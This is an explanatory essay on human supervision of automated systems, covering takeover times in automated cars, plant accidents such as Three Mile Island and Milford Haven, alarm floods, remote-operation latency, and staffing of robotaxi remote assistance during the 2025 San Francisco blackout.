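Someone who has noticed a fault still has to look over the situation, work out what is wrong, choose a response and carry it out. Researchers call the time available for these steps the time budget. A takeover, in which a person takes control from the automation, succeeds only if the person can complete the steps within that time.

### Two time budgets

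Suppose an automated car is travelling at 65 mph on a motorway when its sensors pick up a stopped lorry 200 metres ahead. The car covers 29 metres every second, and firm braking, at 6 metres per second squared, would stop it in 70 metres. That leaves 130 metres, or about 4.5 seconds, before somebody has to brake. If the software spends half a second confirming that the lorry is real, the driver has about four seconds to start braking.

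A driver who brakes 2.7 seconds after the alert stops about 36 metres short of the lorry, while one who takes five seconds hits it at about 43 mph. To give the driver ten seconds, the car would have to detect the lorry about 375 metres away, which is beyond the reliable range of many car sensors. So a ten-second warning is realistic mainly for predictable events, such as reaching the end of the stretch of road where the car can drive itself.

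In a chemical plant, the crew has more time to act, but it is harder to judge how much. In the stirred vessel whose cooling pump has stopped, suppose the alarm sounds at 90°C, when the temperature is rising by 1°C a minute. Once the temperature passes 120°C, the standby pump can no longer bring it down. The reaction speeds up as it gets hotter. If the rate of heating doubles with every 10°C, the vessel takes 7.2 minutes to reach 100°C, another 3.6 to reach 110°C and another 1.8 to reach 120°C. The crew therefore has 12.6 minutes to act, compared with 30 if the temperature kept rising at a steady rate.

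The operator might need one minute to find the right screen, three to compare the temperature with the pressure and water flow, one to decide, and one to start the standby pump, which takes another two minutes to have an effect. That totals eight minutes and leaves about four and a half to spare. If the operator first spends five minutes suspecting a faulty thermometer, the pump will take effect too late.

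The driver has little to diagnose, because a lorry in the road is obvious and braking is nearly always right. The plant operator spends more time on diagnosis than on any other step, and its length is also the hardest to predict.

### How quickly drivers take over

Most of the evidence on takeover times comes from driving simulators. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, and only five of the studies used a real car. In a typical study, the participant reads or plays a game while the car drives itself, an alert sounds, and the researchers time how long the participant takes to brake, steer or press a button. The average across all the studies' conditions was 2.7 seconds, but the averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.7 to 19.8 seconds.

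Much of this range comes from how urgent the situation was. Participants in one study braked 0.9 seconds after a red stop sign appeared, while those in another responded 19.8 seconds into a 60-second countdown. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite found that drivers took an average of 1.1 seconds when they had three seconds to respond and 3.0 seconds when they had seven. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seats, so the averages reflect both how fast they could respond and how much of a hurry they thought they were in.

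Some conditions delay drivers' takeovers whether or not they are in a hurry. Holding a phone or other device added 1.3 seconds on average. At 65 mph, a car travels nearly 39 metres in that time, enough to use up the margin in front of the lorry. Alerts that drivers could hear or feel saved about 1.4 seconds compared with alerts they could only see, although few studies tested this. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers’ takeover time*, a meta-analysis of 42 papers, sorts side tasks by whether they occupy the eyes, ears, hands or mind. In Zhang and colleagues' statistical model, holding a device and doing tasks that occupied the eyes both delayed takeovers, but listening and hard thinking made no clear difference.

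Drivers were also one second faster at their second takeover than at their first. This makes average takeover times shorter in experiments than they would be in real driving, because participants often do several takeovers in an hour, while the owner of a reliable car might go months without one.

### Control after the first touch

These studies measure the time until the driver first brakes, steers or presses the button, but the driver may not be in proper control by then. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that the meta-analysis measured how quickly people took over, not how well. They add that it used averages, whereas collisions happen to unusually slow drivers. Conditions with longer average times also had a wider spread of times, so a long average is a sign that some drivers took much longer still.

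Drivers first touch the controls early because doing so requires little knowledge. A startled driver can press the brake before understanding the scene. Steering round the lorry is harder, because the driver has to know whether there is a car in the next lane and watch it for a moment to judge how fast it is approaching. The driver also has to get used to how the car responds to the wheel. In the 2014 simulator study by Merat and colleagues, in which some drivers got control back after looking away from the road, drivers took 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again, enough time for a car at 65 mph to travel more than a kilometre.

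According to one of the reviews that Zhang and colleagues summarise, drivers take over better when they have more time, and less than seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver. According to another review, ten seconds is adequate. The United Nations rules of 2020 for cars that drive themselves on motorways generally require the car to wait at least ten seconds before it starts a minimal risk manoeuvre if the driver does not respond to a request to take over.

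Neither figure helps a driver who has four seconds to react to a lorry. Uber's safety driver in Tempe started to steer about a second after looking up, which was faster than average but too late to prevent the collision. The car therefore has to brake by itself for sudden hazards at speed.

### Out-of-the-loop experiments

A driver who looks up can see a lorry ahead, but someone who takes over a task that mainly involves making decisions may have to work out what the automation has been doing and why. In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this with a navigation task for car journeys. Some participants made every decision themselves. Others had an expert system that made recommendations, acted with the participant's consent, acted unless the participant vetoed it, or decided everything alone. The system then failed, and everyone had to navigate without it.

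Participants who had been using the system took longer to make decisions than those who had worked by hand all along, and the delay was greatest after full automation. They noticed the basic facts about as well as the others but understood less well what those facts meant for the journey. Endsley and Kiris thought this was most likely because the participants had stopped working things out for themselves and were only watching. Monitoring the displays more diligently would not solve this, since the participants were already taking in the data.

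The 2014 analysis by Onnasch and colleagues combined this experiment with 17 others. It measured the degree of automation by how much of the sensing, analysis, decision and action the machine did. The degree of automation had an average correlation of 0.51 with performance while the automation worked. (A correlation of 1 would mean that more automation always went with better performance, and −1 that it always went with worse.) The correlation was −0.34 with performance after the automation failed and −0.29 with situation awareness. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. These losses were most likely once the automation began to choose what to do, rather than only helping people analyse the situation.

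### The dispute over experienced operators

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, objected that only four of the 18 studies had participants who weren't students. Those four showed little sign of the pattern. In one, air traffic controllers performed about equally well on every measure regardless of the degree of automation.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, then tested the lumberjack effect with licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear plant. The crews followed their procedures either without help from software or with software doing one of three increasing shares of the work. Their situation awareness improved as the software did more, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts a decline. They coped with failures about as well at every setting, and their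 workload did not change measurably.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, several of whom worked on the 2014 analysis, disputed this in a reply, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They pointed out that a valve in the simulated plant had failed, while the software kept working and could still help the crew with the fault. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the automation itself breaks down or gives bad advice, such as suggesting the wrong step.

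They also criticised the measure of situation awareness, which tested whether operators knew how important each plant reading was at that moment. An operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Each group had only eight crews, perhaps too few to reveal a difference in how they handled failures. The crews' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop.

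The first of these objections explains most of the conflict. The experiment found that working software did not make crews worse at handling a stuck valve, as one would expect. Experience may matter too. Licensed operators understand their plant and check each other's work, while the students in a typical experiment have had a few hours' training and work alone. Experienced operators can also learn when a system tends to fail, but in many experiments it fails at random.

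The other studies with experienced people are inconclusive. Jamieson and Skraaning's table lists five studies with military staff, controllers, pilots or nuclear operators, and only one reports how well people did their main task after taking it back from the automation. The correlations count only statistically significant differences, so a small study can score zero even if there is a real effect. Wickens and colleagues call the question open, which seems fair. Engineers should not assume that professionals will struggle as students do, but there is little evidence that professionals won't.

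### Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds, and a relief valve opened to let off pressure. The valve should have closed about ten seconds later, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

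The designers had connected a light on the panel to the electrical signal for closing the valve, and nothing on the panel directly showed the valve's position. When the light went out, the operators wrongly concluded that the valve had closed. They also misinterpreted the rising water level in the pressuriser, the tank that regulates pressure in the cooling system. Water was boiling elsewhere in the system, and the steam was pushing water into the tank, but the operators thought the rising level meant that the system had too much water.

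Emergency pumps started automatically two minutes into the accident. The operators had been trained never to let the pressuriser fill up, so they cut back the flow a few minutes later. More than 100 alarms had gone off by then. The printer that logged alarms fell more than two hours behind, and the gauges that would have shown the leak were on the back of the control panel.

The top of the reactor core was exposed after a little over 100 minutes. A supervisor who had just arrived suspected the relief valve, and at 142 minutes the crew closed a backup valve behind it, which stopped the leak. By the end of the accident, about half the core had melted, but the containment building held nearly all the radioactive material.

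Closing the backup valve took moments, and the crew had well over an hour to do it safely. They ran out of time because they were sure of a wrong diagnosis and interpreted each new fact to fit it. The newcomer was not committed to that diagnosis, which is why it is a good idea to bring in another person early in a puzzling fault, even if the people already there are competent. The symptom-based procedures that nuclear crews now follow would have required this crew to keep the pumps running.

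### Milford Haven

The crew at Texaco's refinery near Milford Haven in Wales had even longer. On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm upset the plant and started a fire. Operators shut down most of the affected units but tried to keep one running. About five hours later, some 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people.

A valve that should have let liquid out of a distillation column was shut, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing in, filled the column and spilled into the pipes leading to the flare, where the refinery burns off waste gas. One of these pipes was corroded and eventually broke. To find the cause, the operators needed to notice that more liquid was entering the column than leaving it. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's safety regulator, HSE, criticises the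 control-room screens for giving no overview of the process. It also lists poor maintenance of the instruments, a plant change that nobody had properly assessed, and the attempt to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Nobody can diagnose a fault while reading and acknowledging messages at that rate, and the few useful alarms looked much like the rest.

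In both accidents, the crews had plenty of time at first, but it helped them little because their displays suggested the wrong explanation or none. This is a warning for supporters of the second view, who count on people having time to think.

### Limiting and ranking alarms

An alarm should mean that the operator has to act. The process industries' best-known guidance on alarms comes from EEMUA, an association of companies that use engineering equipment. An Energy Institute briefing note (2011) compares EEMUA's recommendations with actual figures from several industries.

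| | Recommended | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 900 |
| Alarms left standing, on average | 9 | 50 | 100 | 65 | 35 |
| Peak alarms in ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 | 180 |

The limit of 144 a day is one alarm every ten minutes, which gives the operator time to investigate and respond before the next one. At ten in ten minutes, the operator has a minute for each. The IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an alarm flood, and considers the flood over once the rate drops below five. The rate at Milford Haven was equivalent to 250 in ten minutes. The power industry's peak figure in the table is even higher, so floods this large were not limited to one badly run refinery.

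Engineers assign each alarm a priority based on how serious the consequences would be and how soon the operator must act. The ranking helps only if few alarms are high priority. EEMUA recommends ranking about 80% of alarms as low priority and only 5% as high, but in every industry the Energy Institute compared, only a quarter were low and 35% were high. If 5% of the 275 alarms at Milford Haven had been high priority, the operators would have had about 14 of them, or one every 47 seconds. At 35%, they would have had 96, or one every seven seconds.

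The simplest way to reduce the number of alarms is to delete those that require no action. Software can suppress others, and a bulletin on alarm systems from the NIH (2022), the US medical research agency, describes two methods. One adjusts alarm settings to the state of the equipment, so that a pump someone has deliberately switched off does not trigger a low-flow alarm. The other temporarily hides the alarms that engineers expect after a shutdown and displays only the most relevant ones.

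Hiding alarms can be risky because designers have to decide in advance which ones will not matter. This is safe after an ordinary shutdown, but in an unforeseen fault, a normally routine alarm could be the clue the crew needs. Operators should therefore be able to call up the hidden alarms.

### Delay over a distance

Latency, the delay in the connection, also reduces the time remote staff have to act. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, gives the latency figures that robotaxi and driverless lorry companies supplied.

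| Company | Average delay in one direction | Worst case, if reported |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 150 ms to staff in the US, 250 ms to staff overseas | |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | |
| Motional | 300 ms from vehicle to staff, 80 ms back | |
| Zoox | | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

If a remote driver's connection has a delay of 250 milliseconds each way, the driver sees the road as it was a quarter of a second ago, and a command takes another quarter of a second to reach the car. At 25 mph, the car travels 5.6 metres in that half-second, and it travels further while the driver reacts.

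Delay also makes steering unstable. A remote driver who sees the car drifting left turns the wheel to the right, then turns it further because the picture hasn't changed yet. By the time the picture shows the first correction, the car is swinging too far right. Driving slowly and making small corrections helps. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, the car moves only 2.2 metres in half a second. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but Tesla gave no figure for its own delay.

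With remote assistance, the car steers itself, so none of those corrections has to cross the network. An extra tenth of a second matters little in an exchange that takes several seconds. Advice can still go out of date, for example if a school bus extends its stop sign just after the agent has looked at the picture. Markey's office raises the possibility that this happened when a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after an agent gave it wrong information. It offers no evidence that delay was the cause, and the agent may have misread the scene.

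Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, agree that remote assistance copes better than remote driving with a weak network. However, an assistant can normally help only once the vehicle has stopped, which may hold up traffic. A remote driver could take over while the vehicle is still moving, then drive it through a long stretch of roadworks. Hans works for Vay, which sells remote driving, but the point is reasonable. Still, a remote driver taking over a moving vehicle has as little time to react as a driver in the car, and network delay shortens that time further. Brettin and colleagues also consider it almost impossible to guarantee a connection reliable enough for safety, so the vehicle needs to be able to cope when the link fails, even if the average delay is short.

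### What each view gains, and what would settle the rest

The second view is stronger on fast roads. A person who has to respond within four seconds cannot be the main protection against a stopped lorry, whether they are in the car or supervising it remotely. The first view is stronger in plants, where a trained crew may have ten minutes or several hours to act, provided that the displays show what the equipment is actually doing and the alarms stay readable. Endsley and Kiris provide some support for the third view, since people in their study who kept part of the decision understood more when they had to take over. The main open question is whether this is also true of professionals.

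A better experiment would put more than eight licensed crews per group in a full simulator and make the software itself fail, for instance by recommending a plausible but wrong step. The researchers would ask each crew for the actual state of valves and tanks just before the failure, then time how long the crew took to reach the right diagnosis. Adding a group of novices would show how well results from students apply to licensed crews. The NRC has already done similar work, running three large experiments on novices doing common control-room tasks and a fourth on formerly licensed operators to check the findings.

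Carmakers could publish how long the slowest 1% of real takeovers took, along with the average, and how well drivers steered in the 40 seconds after taking over. Robotaxi companies could publish how long their staff take to give a correct answer and how often the first answer is wrong. If wrong answers are rare and most slow answers go to vehicles that have already stopped somewhere harmless, a network delay of a quarter of a second will hardly matter.

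## How many machines one person can supervise

Robotaxi companies need each remote worker to help many cars, and factories have to decide how many robot cells to give one operator. The best-known way to estimate how many machines one person can supervise comes from research on mobile robots.

### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two quantities. Neglect tolerance (NT) is how long a robot keeps performing acceptably after the person stops attending to it. Interaction effort (IE) is roughly how long each intervention takes, including the time the person spends thinking. The formula is

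fan-out = (NT + IE) / IE.

Suppose a robot drives in a set direction until it reaches an obstacle, which takes nine minutes on average, and a person needs one minute to look at the scene and set a new direction. The robot needs the person for one minute in every ten, so one person could in theory run ten robots. Either halving the length of each intervention or doubling the time the robot can run alone would raise this number, called the fan-out, to 19.

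A longer neglect tolerance is not always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot can go longer without help simply by driving more slowly. They also expect each intervention to take longer as the number of robots grows, because the person has to remember what each one was doing.

The formula assumes that the operator responds as soon as a vehicle needs help. In *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Nehme and Cummings (2007) describe three kinds of waiting. A vehicle may sit idle while the operator plans its new route, while the operator is busy with another vehicle, or because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. Their revised formula adds the second and third kinds to the time each intervention takes. If the robot in the example waits an average of one minute while the operator is busy and one minute before the operator notices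 it, its fan-out is 9 / (1 + 1 + 1) + 1, or 4 instead of 10.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, found that the predicted number of drones one operator could control fell by up to 67% when their simulation included the time drones spent waiting for the operator. Most of the waiting came from operators losing track of the situation. Even in a highly automated system where operators dealt only with exceptions, the predicted number fell by 36%. Since robotaxi agents do not watch the cars, a stuck car that has not asked for help may wait until somebody else reports it.

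People may also intervene before a robot needs them. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) separates how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator thinks it can. In its experiment, the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots people could handle.

### Comparing ratios between industries

In published work, supervision ranges from two or three people for one robot to one person for 12 to 16 robots. *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* (Saephan and Sadler, 2025) describes a NASA experiment in which licensed pilots each managed either 4 or 12 simulated air taxis and spoke to air traffic control for all of them. With 12, the pilots rated their workload near the top of the scale. A NASA working group has suggested that the number of aircraft matters less than the number of exceptions that need a person.

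The same is probably true of ports and mines. Suppose an automated port crane needs a remote operator for two minutes, to lower a container onto a lorry, after every ten minutes of working alone. The formula gives six cranes per operator. If a driverless mine truck needs five minutes of help after every four hours of working alone, the formula gives 49 trucks per operator. The difference comes from how often and how long the machines need help, not from the operators' skill. A mine can also keep the public off its roads, so a truck that waits for help mainly reduces the mine's output. A ratio from one industry is therefore a poor guide to safe staffing in another.

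### Why average workload misleads

Requests for help arrive irregularly, so a queue can form even when the operator has enough time to handle them all. Saephan and Sadler use the simplest standard model of a queue, with one operator, random arrivals and varying handling times. If the operator is busy a share *r* of the time, the average wait before the operator starts on a request is the average handling time multiplied by *r* / (1 − *r*). The table assumes an average handling time of one minute.

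| Requests per hour | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 1 minute |
| 42 | 70% | 2.3 minutes |
| 48 | 80% | 4 minutes |
| 54 | 90% | 9 minutes |
| 57 | 95% | 19 minutes |

Going from 48 requests an hour to 57 adds less than a fifth to the work but makes the wait almost five times as long. The operator is then busy 95% of the time, which might look efficient to a manager who doesn't see the wait. Saephan and Sadler cite earlier studies in which people supervising several drones performed worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time or less than 40%.

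Agents who share one queue answer requests much sooner than the same people working separately. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents for 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. Waymo has not disclosed how often its cars request help, so the estimate below assumes that every car is on the road, that each makes one request an hour, and that each request takes an agent one minute. The requests would then keep 50 of the 70 agents busy on average. If each agent looked after a fixed group of 43 cars, a request would wait two and a half minutes on average. If any free agent could answer, as at Waymo, fewer than one request in 100 would have to wait.

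The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If each request took two minutes instead of one, the work would need 100 agents. Under any assumptions, 70 agents can give 3,000 cars an average of at most 84 seconds each per hour. The ratio is also out of date, since *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) puts the fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 cars in October.

Sharing a queue works because cars normally need help at different times and for different reasons. If a power cut made 500 cars request help in the same minute, with only 20 agents free on average, the backlog would take about 25 minutes to clear. Those 500 requests would add less than 1% to the day's total, and the daily average would barely change.

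The backlog lasts longer if the cars keep meeting the same problem. If each of the 500 cars asked again every ten minutes, they would add 50 requests a minute to the usual 50, but the agents can answer only 70. The queue would grow until so many cars were standing still that new requests slowed.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a human agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the reply. They drove through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

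Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Some traffic signals were out from noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 3 pm, Waymo began calling cars back because its own depots were losing power. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose far above usual and agents took longer to answer, so some cars waited at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

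Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the blackout area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car could not proceed without outside help. (Some reports have mistaken this for the number of cars.) In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff or emergency crews had to retrieve the rest, and SFCTA, the county's transport authority, counts at least 63 manual retrievals. Waymo cautions that ordinary congestion caused some of the stops and that some of the retrieved cars were parked out of the way.

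*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, identifies 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six the Saturday before. Seven involved Waymo cars that blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

Waymo cars also got in the way of three emergency responses:

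- At about 2:20 pm, firefighters arriving at the burning substation had to move a Waymo car to let other crews in.
- An ambulance crew that set out at 5:14 pm met a disabled Waymo car on the way. Staff called Waymo at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- A Waymo car blocked a fire crew on the way to another fire. A dispatcher who called Waymo to have it moved was still on hold at 5:53 pm, 21 minutes after the city had first asked driverless car companies to avoid the area.

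During the blackout, dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services. The calls took more than two and a half hours in total, mostly on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. Passengers also had trouble getting through. One rider tried customer support for about three minutes, then gave up and walked (Fortune, 2025). The blackout therefore overloaded several groups of staff at once, and more people answering the cars' questions would not have shortened the hotline queue.

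Waymo explained that it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when it had few cars, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. This is plausible. Before Waymo published its account, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the cars might have lost their connection or rejected the agents' advice, or that Waymo had a poor system for sorting requests. The first two seem unlikely to have been the main cause, since almost all the cars eventually drove on. A poor sorting system could have made the backlog worse. Smith also noticed that some stuck cars were blocking each other, so agents may have needed to free them in a particular order.

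The explanation does not account for the car at the substation, which was in the way more than two hours before the requests surged. The hotline had also failed earlier, on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting effective help. Waymo dealt with that problem only after a text from the mayor.

Waymo has since added an internal alert that goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Its staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, a Waymo manager told a city hearing in March that the company "did not perform well" and would now keep a line open during large events. SFCTA adds that Waymo has given its hotline staff more training and set up a system for prioritizing problems.

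### Later mass stoppages

Later mass stoppages do not appear to have had this cause. On the evening of 31 March 2026, about 80 to 100 cars run by Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped on main roads in Wuhan. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) attributes this to the cars losing their connection to Baidu's servers, which made them stop where they were. Other vehicles rear-ended some of them, and one passenger spent nearly two hours on an elevated road before the police came. The police's preliminary finding was a system fault. Baidu had not published the cause when FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported in September that the service had partly restarted.

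If the connection did fail, more agents would not have helped, because they could not have reached the cars. A draft of China's mandatory safety standard requires a car to control itself sensibly when its connection is unstable or remote assistance fails.

The stoppage in San Francisco on 4 July 2026 is harder to explain. Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in the Presidio, a large park, as crowds left a fireworks show. Some ran out of power and had to be towed. Waymo blamed extreme congestion, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Many people nearby also lost mobile phone service, so the cars may have lost their connection too. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of automated vehicles, told the station that a few dozen assistants could not free 100 cars at once. He may well be right, but nobody has published evidence that a backlog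 of requests held the cars up that night.

Dark signals apparently did not cause the 4 July stoppage, so marking a blackout area on the cars' map would not have prevented it. In both San Francisco stoppages, many cars met the same difficulty in the same part of the city. Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that the mayor, Daniel Lurie, afterwards asked the state to make Waymo prove that it could handle such situations. Waymo replied that it had successfully served other big events, including the Super Bowl and World Cup matches.

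### What companies keep confidential

The report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey gives no request rates, and no staffing ratio for any of the seven companies. Waymo published its February figures separately, but at the March hearing two weeks later it declined to tell city officials the ratio of remote staff to cars in operation or how long the stopped cars had blocked traffic.

Waymo had also refused at first to tell the state how many stops there had been. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo called the number a trade secret on 9 January. The company disclosed it three weeks later but said it was not giving up its claim to keep similar data confidential in future. Waymo also argues that the count can mislead, because only an expert reviewing each stop can tell whether the car needed help.

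SFMTA replies that the city cannot plan for emergencies without knowing where the cars stopped and for how long. The city has the better case here. Competitors might learn something about the quality of a company's software from its overall request rate, but anyone on the street can see where a car is stopped. If the counts mislead, publishing the length of each stop would correct much of the problem, because readers could then tell a two-minute wait in traffic from a 40-minute obstruction.

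### Remedies

The most direct remedy is more staff for emergencies. Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the drone studies and is a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, calls for backup remote operations in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Keeping the whole reserve at their desks would be wasteful and might make agents less alert. In the example above, doubling the team to 140 would leave agents busy only 36% of the time on an ordinary day, below the 40% at which performance suffered in the drone studies. It makes more sense to train people who normally do other work and can log in within minutes. The company also needs reserves for the hotline and for the crews who fetch cars. The Voice of San Francisco reports a suggestion from the hearing that Waymo use workers from delivery companies such as DoorDash to help with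 stalled cars.

Triage, or answering the most urgent requests first, costs less. *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) warns that the consequences can be catastrophic when operators do not attend to high-priority tasks in time. A car in front of an ambulance should come before one in a quiet side street, and a car blocking six others should come before those six. But the software may not be able to tell that an ambulance is behind the car, so triage also depends on someone answering the hotline.

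Better software usually reduces the number of requests, which relieves everyone. In the example, the 500 affected cars would have to send requests less than half as often to bring the total within the agents' capacity. Removing the confirmation checks would also reduce requests, but some of those checks may prevent a car from entering an intersection at the wrong moment. Waymo could show whether they do by publishing how often agents answered "no".

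Agents can also command many cars at once, for example by marking a blackout area or ordering every car in a district to park. This saves them from deciding for each car separately, but a single mistake then affects hundreds of cars. An order to park could fill streets that fire engines need, so the company should agree on parking places with the city beforehand.

If none of this is enough, the company can run fewer cars. Cummings and Koopman both want regulators to set extra permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size, and SFMTA wants emergency plans to scale with the fleet. Hiring agents in proportion to the cars may not solve the problem, because larger teams handle ordinary requests more efficiently, which gives companies a reason to cut spare capacity. With five times as many cars in the example, the company would need 250 agents for ordinary work and 350 to keep the same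 proportion of agents to cars. But it could employ only 280 and still answer more than nine in ten requests immediately. That would leave 30 spare agents instead of 100, although the next blackout might affect five times as many cars. A limit on the number of cars in one district would address this shortage more directly than a limit on the whole fleet.

### How to tell whether there are enough staff

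Even an up-to-date ratio of cars to agents does not show whether there are enough staff. Regulators would need the number of requests and of agents on duty in each five-minute period, along with how long the slowest 1% of requests waited. They would also need the length and location of every long stop, and the waiting times on the emergency hotline. The figures for the worst hours of the year should be separate, since a good annual average could easily hide an evening like 20 December.

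A company could also test itself before the next emergency by replaying that evening's requests in a simulator, increased in line with the growth of its fleet. The staff of an ordinary shift could answer them on top of a normal evening's requests, while city dispatchers call the hotline without warning. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a city supervisor said at the hearing that the law now requires an answer within 30 seconds, which could serve as the pass mark.

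## What supervisors need to know and how they are chosen

Adding agents shortens a queue of questions only if the agents can answer them. A supervisor's expertise has at least seven parts, and employers test some much more thoroughly than others.

An operator needs to understand the process to know what a reading means. At Milford Haven, for example, operators could have found the shut valve by comparing the liquid entering the column with the liquid leaving it.

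Supervisors also need to know how the automation decides and where it fails. Shi and colleagues point out that if a car has stopped for an object in the road and a remote assistant tells it that the way is clear, the car may then ignore the object, so it may no longer avoid a collision reliably. They conclude that the assistant has to keep watching while the car is outside the conditions its software can handle. An assistant who knew a lot about roads but little about the software would see no reason to keep watching.

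Fault diagnosis means finding the cause of a symptom. In Germany, every driverless vehicle has a "technical supervisor" who assists it remotely. When the vehicle stops itself, the supervisor has to find out why, and whether it needed to stop, before it moves on. Setting priorities matters most when several things go wrong at once, for example when twenty cars are waiting for help and one of them is blocking an ambulance. Interiano lists prioritising among the skills Aurora wants in its remote staff. Some jobs still include manual control. A Tesla operator may have to steer a stuck car out of the way, and a factory technician may have to use a handheld controller to back a robot arm out of a collision.

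Supervisors also have to communicate with crews and emergency services. A firefighter needs someone who can make out a street name on a noisy line and say whether the car is about to move. Supervisors must also know when to stop the system or call someone. Waymo has a clear rule that its agents should escalate if the connection becomes too slow, but it is harder to write a rule for agents who can see the scene clearly and don't understand it.

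On the first view, one operator or crew needs nearly all of this expertise, because there may be no time to fetch a specialist. On the second view, the machine is already in a safe state, so a company can divide the expertise among several people.

### One fault at three levels

In 1983, the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen divided behaviour at work into skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based levels. In *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, the drone researcher Missy Cummings (2014) uses these levels to decide which tasks to automate. A single factory fault can involve all three. Suppose a station applies a 3-gram bead of sealant round the rim of each metal cover, and the bead starts coming out thin.

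A worker applying the sealant with a hand-held gun slows their hand when they see the bead thinning. This is skill-based behaviour, a practised movement that corrects the difference between what the worker sees and what they want. It takes so little thought that the worker may not remember doing it.

Suppose a robot applies the sealant, and its panel shows a code for low pressure. A chart beside the panel tells the operator to change the drum, and to replace the nozzle if the code stays on. Following the chart is rule-based behaviour, which Rasmussen compared to cooking from a recipe. The operator doesn't have to know why the remedy works, but must choose the right rule. At Three Mile Island, the crew followed a rule against letting the pressuriser fill up, which was the wrong rule for a leak.

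On another day, the drum is full, the nozzle is new, the pressure is normal and there is no code, but the bead is thin for a while after lunch. No chart covers this, so the operator must reason from how the equipment works, which is knowledge-based behaviour. Perhaps the sealant cools and thickens in the hose during the break, and the usual pressure pushes less of it out. The operator weighs a few beads and finds that they weigh 2.4 grams just after lunch and 3 grams an hour later, which fits that explanation.

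The explanation also shows why it is better to flush the hose before restarting than to raise the pressure. If the output rises in proportion to the pressure, raising the pressure by a quarter would bring the bead back to 3 grams after lunch. But once the sealant was warm again, the bead would be 3.75 grams, and the excess would squeeze out of the joint. The operator adds flushing the hose to the chart, which makes it a rule from then on.

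### What automation leaves to people

An engineer can then program the robot to flush its own hose after every break. This is roughly why automation leaves people with mostly knowledge-based work. An automatic controller needs a target and a measurable error, which skill-based tasks have, and a rule is already close to a program. Cummings therefore considers skill-based tasks the best candidates for automation if the sensors are reliable, and rule-based tasks possible candidates if engineers have tested the rules well. People are left to handle the situations nobody has written a rule for, which become more unusual as engineers add rules.

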